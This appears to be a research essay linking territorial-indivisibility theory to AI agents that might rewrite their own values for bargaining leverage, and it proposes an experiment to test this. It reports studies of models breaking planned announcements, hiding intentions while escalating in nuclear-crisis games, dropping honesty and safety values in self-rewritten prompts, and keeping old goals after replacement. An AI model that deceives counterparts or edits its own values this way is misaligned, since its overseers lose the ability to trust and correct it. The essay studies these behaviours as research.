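Researchers can also find out how much governments can do by looking at schools. Hein Goemans of the University of Rochester has planned surveys in Ecuador and Venezuela. Both countries drastically changed the official boundaries of their homelands, Ecuador in 1995–96 and Venezuela in 1966–67. The surveys would compare people who finished school before and after the change. If the younger group pictures a different homeland, this would support the first step in Henripin's theory, that education can create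 an attachment to land, but it wouldn't show why a government had wanted to create one.

Motives are especially hard to identify because leaders may call a territory indivisible as a tactic, but the public has to sincerely believe the claim, or it won't punish them for retreating. After a generation, the leaders may themselves have learned the claim at school. A demand that began as a tactic can then be sincerely believed by everyone who makes it.

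### More wars and more settlements

Larger datasets show what tends to follow when states value land for symbolic reasons, whatever their leaders' motives. Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, studied 191 territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. Claims with high symbolic value, such as those to homelands or sacred sites, led to more armed disputes and wars, as they expected. But states were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over these claims, which they had expected to be harder to settle peacefully.

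Henripin's theory allows for both results, since a claim can either clarify a state's bottom line or remove the bargaining range. Two simpler explanations are that states may negotiate more often about land they care about, and that the same claim can lead first to a war and then to a treaty.

Symbolic value may also make a concession safer for the other side. *Homelands and Nationalism* (Shelef and Koo, 2021) reviews work by Schultz and Goemans suggesting that a homeland claim can make limited aims more believable. If B gives A $80 today, A might demand the other $20 tomorrow. B has less reason to fear this if A's public cares only about a well-defined area.

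Nadav Shelef researches what happens after a country loses land. In an article for Good Authority, he describes a study of every new international border drawn between 1945 and 1996, apart from those created by decolonisation. He used the US government's translations of foreign news broadcasts to see how leaders talked about the land on the other side. If they mourned it as part of the fatherland, called for reunification or described the new border as an amputation, he counted the land as part of their homeland.

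Shelef found that violent international conflict followed 61% of new borders that cut through a homeland, compared with 43% of other new borders. War followed 19% and 7%, respectively. The pattern remained after Shelef controlled for earlier conflict, ethnic ties across the border, the economic and military value of the land, and several other factors.

His method records what leaders say, so a leader who talks about the fatherland for leverage counts the same as one who means it. The results therefore cover both manufactured and sincere claims, but they don't show whether one kind is more dangerous than the other. Leaders may also start to talk this way because they already expect a fight.

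These studies count wars, agreements and claims, so they do not show whether governments obtained better terms by making land indivisible than they would have otherwise. The tactic may work more often than famous disputes such as Ulster and Jerusalem suggest, because when an opponent gives in at once, there is no long conflict to study. Or it may rarely work, and leaders may use it for the support it brings them at home.

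### Whether a nation can take it back

Some nations keep up a claim to lost land much longer than others. Shelef (2020) notes in *How Homelands Change* that China's claim to Taiwan and Syria's claim to the Golan Heights seem to persist indefinitely. Germany's claim to the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers has faded, as have Pakistan's claim to Bangladesh and Italy's claims to Istria and Dalmatia.

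Shelef measured how long nations kept describing lost land as part of their homeland, for all ethnic homelands that lost territory between 1945 and 1996. Longer-lasting democracies were significantly less likely to keep doing so. He argues that nations can stop claiming land through a kind of evolution, without any leader renouncing it. Political movements within a country define the homeland's borders differently, and over time the more successful definitions displace the rest.

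The reasons a party gives for a claim affect how easily the claim fades. Shelef and Koo cite West Germany's Christian Democrats, who appealed to international law and self-determination. That argument helped justify reunion with the Saar and East Germany. But once Poland became a democracy, the same argument undermined the party's claim to the land beyond the Oder and Neisse.

This is compatible with Goddard's account, in which political competition creates indivisible claims, if the effect of competition depends on how long it lasts. During a crisis, a politician can gain by demanding more than a rival. Over decades, a party that keeps demanding land it can't get may lose to one that campaigns on something else.

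Shelef and Koo report that conflict over lost land tends to decline when nations stop calling it part of their homeland. But Shelef warns in the concluding chapter of his book on homelands that a new border usually doesn't bring about this change by itself.

The passage of time doesn't reliably help either. Hassner, in *The Path to Intractability*, argues that as disputes get older, people come to see the territory as more of a single whole, with clearer boundaries and fewer possible substitutes. Hassner studies ongoing disputes, while Shelef studies land that a nation has already lost. Hassner's account also suggests that land can become indivisible as a dispute ages, without a leader's plan or a careless choice of words.

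Northern Ireland shows that even an old and violent dispute can become divisible again. Goddard contrasts it with Jerusalem from 1998 onward, and writes of growing confidence that Northern Ireland is moving towards permanent peace. But the change took most of a century, so a leader who makes land indivisible to win one negotiation may leave the consequences to people not yet born.

### What carries over to an agent that edits its own values

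The lesson of Outer Mongolia also applies to self-modifying agents. If Henripin is right, Beijing limited its own ability to compromise only in disputes with opponents it could risk confronting. It could be selective because each campaign concerned a particular place. An agent that adopts a general rule against accepting less than 80% of anything is more like a government that declares all its lost land sacred at once, including the part held by a superpower.

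In other ways, an agent would have more control than a government. It could set its threshold at exactly $79 without having to persuade millions of people to care about it. Goddard's kind of lock-in depends heavily on such people, because politicians get trapped by the audiences they have won over and by rivals competing for the same support. An agent acting alone has no such audiences or rivals, though it could still misjudge how its new values would affect its own later behaviour.

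A domestic public also makes a commitment visible. An opponent can read the newspapers and textbooks, watch the protests, and respond while the campaign is still building. An agent might change its values in a moment, leaving the other side less time to object.

Agents that can rewrite their values differ most from political leaders in what happens after a demand fails. A leader who has aroused the public may still want a compromise, and can look for wording that voters will accept. Rival parties can keep arguing for dividing the land until the idea becomes popular again. An agent that has rewritten its values doesn't want to compromise, and has no opposition party inside it to argue for one. Shelef's evolutionary process could still work across a population of agents if their owners replaced those that kept losing deals, but it wouldn't help two agents already in a standoff.

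## Tests of AI systems

So far, the self-modifying agents have all been hypothetical. The prediction that such an agent would give itself a threshold preference combines four claims that researchers can test separately: that an AI agent can change what it wants, that others can see the change, that they concede more because of it, and that the agent makes the change to win those concessions. There is some evidence on each claim, nearly all of it from language models, but no study seems to have tested all four together.

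### Whether an agent can change what it wants

AI systems can already edit themselves. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple programming agent that could rewrite its own code. In each round, an agent studied its test results, proposed a new feature for itself and programmed it. Versions that could still edit code went into an archive, and later rounds mostly built on those with high scores. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start.

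The agents improved their tools and working methods. For example, they learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. But the underlying language model, the benchmark and the rule for choosing which versions to develop stayed the same. A version that pursued some other goal at the expense of its score would have had few successors. The agents got better at a task that people had set, which is different from changing their own preferences.

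Some systems can alter their own weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training data and instructions for updating itself. The changes last, but the model is rewarded for how well the updated version does on a task.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, allowed no training. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its marked answers to practice maths problems, and a limited number of test runs. The model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, once writing the same sentence 549 times. It wrote new values into its weights, and its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. In five of the first eight sessions under this procedure, it withdrew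 its edit. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves, with one falling from 47.5% accuracy to zero.

So at least one model can make a useful edit to its own weights when it can measure the result. An agent could similarly check a new threshold by offering its edited copy a series of splits. But nobody in these experiments tried to edit a preference.

Newer systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that develops new tools for itself while working on a problem. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) mentions "hyperagents", which can also edit the procedure that produces their next edit. But the paper's experiment tests how fixed values affect what coding agents build, so the agents can't choose new values.

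The closest test of a change in goals is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026). Stroganov let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt and could draft a new one, test it on copies of itself, and then keep it or stop. He told the models there was no assigned goal in a third of the 54 runs, and asked them to make themselves better or happier in the rest.

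Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most of each model's runs, usually from the first version. But in 22 runs, a later version dropped words about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier one had used. Some of these words disappeared when models shortened their prompts, in one case to eight words. When Stroganov asked for a happier version, 8 of the 18 final prompts no longer mentioned a user to serve. Models can therefore rewrite a description of what they care about, and a request can change that description substantially.

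Rewriting a model's prompt doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will change. In one run, GPT-4o kept rewriting its own prompt for 101 rounds. Stroganov compared answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's changes, using the model with its older prompt as a blind judge. The judge never reliably preferred either answer. The test measured answer quality, not the model's values, but it suggests that extensive rewriting can have little effect.

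Old goals can also survive a change of instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers rewrote an agent's system prompt partway through a simulation to replace its goal with the opposite one. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently failed to adopt the new goal when the record of their earlier work was still in their context. An agent that publishes a threshold of $80 might likewise accept $50 out of habit, without having meant to deceive anyone.

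### Whether others can see the change

B might learn what A wants from A's choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses this approach to test whether a single utility function can account for a language model's stated preferences across many scenarios. The fit improves as models become more capable. An outsider could run such a test before and after an edit to see what changed. But an agent that wanted to look stubborn could answer accordingly, so the test works best when the agent has no reason to mislead the tester.

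Refusals are hard to interpret even without deception. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports ultimatum games in which twelve models responded to a fixed range of offers, under two sets of payoffs for refusing. A model maximizing its points would have refused any offer below its payoff for refusing. Only one of the twelve had its threshold at that payoff. Three had no threshold, and one of these accepted 10 points in all 540 games, even when refusing would have guaranteed it 40. Two others rejected almost every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earns more points than refusing.

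Another model had no threshold in the standard game. When the payoffs changed, it adopted a threshold typical of people instead of one that suited the new payoffs. The paper treats this sort of threshold as a memorised boundary. Whether a threshold is memorised or reflects a preference may not matter for B's next offer, since an agent that refuses $20 out of habit still refuses it. But it matters if B can reword the offer or change how much the agent loses by refusing, because a habit might change in cases where a preference would not.

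B can't rely on A's announcements either. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six repeated games. In each round, agents made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Most of the broken announcements were planned, including more than 90% of them where deception was most common. The same model could be honest throughout one game and break nearly every announcement in another.

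Some models also treated an announcement as binding while others treated it as non-binding, and the resulting gaps in payoffs appeared immediately and lasted all ten rounds. If A's model treats a published threshold as a promise and B's treats it as an opening move, A and B can reach an impasse even though B has read the threshold in full.

Inspecting code removes some of this doubt, since models in the earlier tests by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could often predict what another player's program would do. However, some of the programs that models submitted in those games used deceptive strategies, even though the other players could read the code. A program also shows only how an agent will act in one game, not what the model that wrote it wants. Reading a preference directly from billions of weights would be much harder, and none of these experiments attempted it.

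### Whether others give way

People can easily make an AI agent stubborn by telling it to be. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) tested agents in a refund negotiation. For most of the conversation, disagreeable agents gave up less than 10% of what they first asked for, while agreeable agents eventually gave up more than 40%. These results show how firmly an agent holds its position, but not whether the other side moves towards it.

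In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), prompts that made an agent angry led to more breakdowns without giving it better leverage. The largest set of results, from a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025), is more favourable to toughness, but only in combination with other qualities. People wrote and refined prompts for agents that then took part in about 120,000 negotiations, and warmth, dominance and planning all mattered to how well the agents did.

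In all three cases, the firmness came from a prompt. An agent told to sound dominant may still accept a poor offer at the end, so its opponent has less reason to give way than if the agent had a real threshold.

Agents can also gain a lot from skill alone. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a fairly small model as a buyer. It scored 0.84 on a measure of how much of the available gain the buyer captured, while GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 0.44. The sellers in this test had no special personality. If an agent can get most of the gain through better technique, it has less reason to risk changing its values.

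A threshold works only if B uses what it knows about A. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their negotiating partners wanted. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. The terms mostly followed the opening offers. If B behaves like these agents, A might get $80 just by asking for it first, or A might adopt a threshold and B might fully understand it but still offer $50.

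Other agents follow their incentives closely. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies a seller who must decide whether to invest before trading with a buyer. Once the seller has invested, the buyer can hold out for a low price. Buyer agents would pay an investing seller at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000. An option, a contract that gives one party the right to trade on agreed terms, could protect the seller, but seller agents invested only if the option ruled out renegotiation, whether or not they were told to maximise profit.

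The agents' choices in this game fit the standard prediction that each party does whatever pays best from that point on. An opponent that reasons this way would take $20 once A's threshold is fixed, but hold out if A could still reverse it.

The models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) were much less willing to yield. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged upwards from alerts and threats. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of these actions, and after 18% of those that involved using tactical nuclear weapons or worse.

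Even these figures overstate how often threats won concessions. The models never used any of their eight options for conceding something, not even a minimal concession. When they de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. If B accepted a demand for $80 25% of the time, A would average $20, less than the $50 it could get from an even split.

But B had strong reasons to resist in the crises. In some scenarios, backing down risked losing allies or the regime, while B in the $100 example loses only money. The contrast with the investment game may also come from how researchers presented the problem. A model that calculates carefully from a table of payoffs may act differently when it plays a leader whose reputation is at stake.

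Refusing to yield sometimes won. In games without a deadline, Claude escalated steadily and won all six of its matches against other models. GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and it lost all four of its matches. Its opponents found it credible and so believed it wouldn't retaliate. When the games had deadlines, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight matches.

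Two tough players did badly against each other. When Claude played a copy of itself, the crisis reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted the full 40 turns. Payne ran just one such match per model, so the comparison only illustrates what the theory predicts.

### Whether agents choose the tactic

Payne also recorded the models' private reasoning, which is the best evidence so far of their motives. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns and wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." But the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly playing a role. It also won only four of its twelve matches against other models.

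Claude gained leverage in another way, by keeping its options open and hiding what it would do. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, gains leverage by showing the seller exactly what he can no longer do.

The models in these crises understood why it can be useful to look unable to back down, but they could not change their own preferences. Stroganov tested models that could, but without an opponent. He searched the 134 prompts from runs without an assigned goal and found no language of domination, manipulation or power-seeking. This is mildly reassuring, but a model alone with its own instructions had nothing to gain by becoming stubborn.

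The surrogate goals tested by Oesterheld and colleagues come closer, because their purpose is to change how others behave. The researchers knew of no earlier experiments on such goals. They also checked whether the new goal made a model more likely to give in to pointless threats. But the researchers chose and installed the goal themselves, so their results show that someone can give a model a preference for strategic reasons, not that a model would do this to itself.

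Agents choose some of their own commitments. Players in open-source games write the programs that bind them, but these programs control only their actions. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate contracts that an outside authority enforces. The contracts are meant to help them cooperate, especially where their positions are unequal and they otherwise do poorly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments could also enable extortion and brinkmanship. No one has yet tested whether agents would use it that way unprompted.

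### An experiment on the whole chain

Researchers could test all four claims by letting agents edit their objectives before dividing $100:

1. A and B both start with the objective of earning as many dollars as possible for their owners. They know that they get nothing if they fail to agree.
2. A may publish a new objective or keep the old one. Its instructions don't mention thresholds or leverage.
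3. The researchers install the new objective in a fresh copy of A that has no record of the old one. They offer this copy every split from $0 to $100 several times and show B which ones it accepts.
4. The new A bargains with B. The researchers measure its success in dollars, whatever it now wants.

The test offers in step 3 would show whether A's preferences changed and give B better evidence than A's word. To find out whether B concedes, the researchers should also assign thresholds to some agents at random. Otherwise, agents that choose thresholds might do well only because they are better negotiators. Another group should keep the original objective and open with a demand for $80. If this group does just as well, the gain comes from the opening demand rather than the new preference.

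A's motive is harder to establish, because a model's account of its reasons may not be accurate. The researchers can learn more by changing what A stands to gain:

| Treatment | What an agent that wants leverage should do |
|---|---|
| B sees the new objective and the test results | Adopt a threshold, if it expects B to give in |
| A knows that B will see neither | Keep its original objective |
| B can offer payments outside the stake | Adopt a threshold only if it also rules out payments |
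| A stored copy of the original A can cancel the change during the talks | Expect B to wait, and keep its original objective |

The most important comparison is between changes B can see and changes it can't. If A adopts thresholds just as often when it knows B can't see them, A isn't adopting them to gain leverage.

The treatment with payments needs a stake other than money, such as the strip of land in the earlier example. There, B could cancel A's gain by asking for money in return. An agent that wrote a refusal of payments into its new objective would show that it had understood that payments could cancel its gain.

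For the change to be reversible, the stored copy must hold the power to cancel it, since the new A would not want to use that power. The investment game suggests that at least some models would treat a reversible change differently from a permanent one.

The experiment could be small. If B gave in 70% of the time to a threshold of $80, about 300 bargains would give the researchers an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from the break-even rate of 62.5%. They would also need to measure what the same agents get without thresholds, since two language models may not split the money evenly. Because the twelve models in the ultimatum games behaved so differently, results from one pair would be weak evidence about others.

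In a further version, both agents could rewrite their objectives without seeing what the other had done. If $80 were the only threshold on offer, they would clash 36% of the time in the random equilibrium described earlier. A lower rate might mean that the agents were coordinating or that they were reluctant to bind themselves. The researchers could tell which by counting how often exactly one agent adopted the threshold.

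Schelling's work may be in the agents' training data, so they might adopt a threshold because the test resembles a textbook problem. Researchers could check this by disguising the problem, for instance as a dispute over computing time. If the agents then stopped adopting thresholds, that would suggest they had learned an example rather than a general tactic. If they never adopted a threshold in any version, this could be because their developers had trained them to be fair, and an agent trained only to win might still adopt one.
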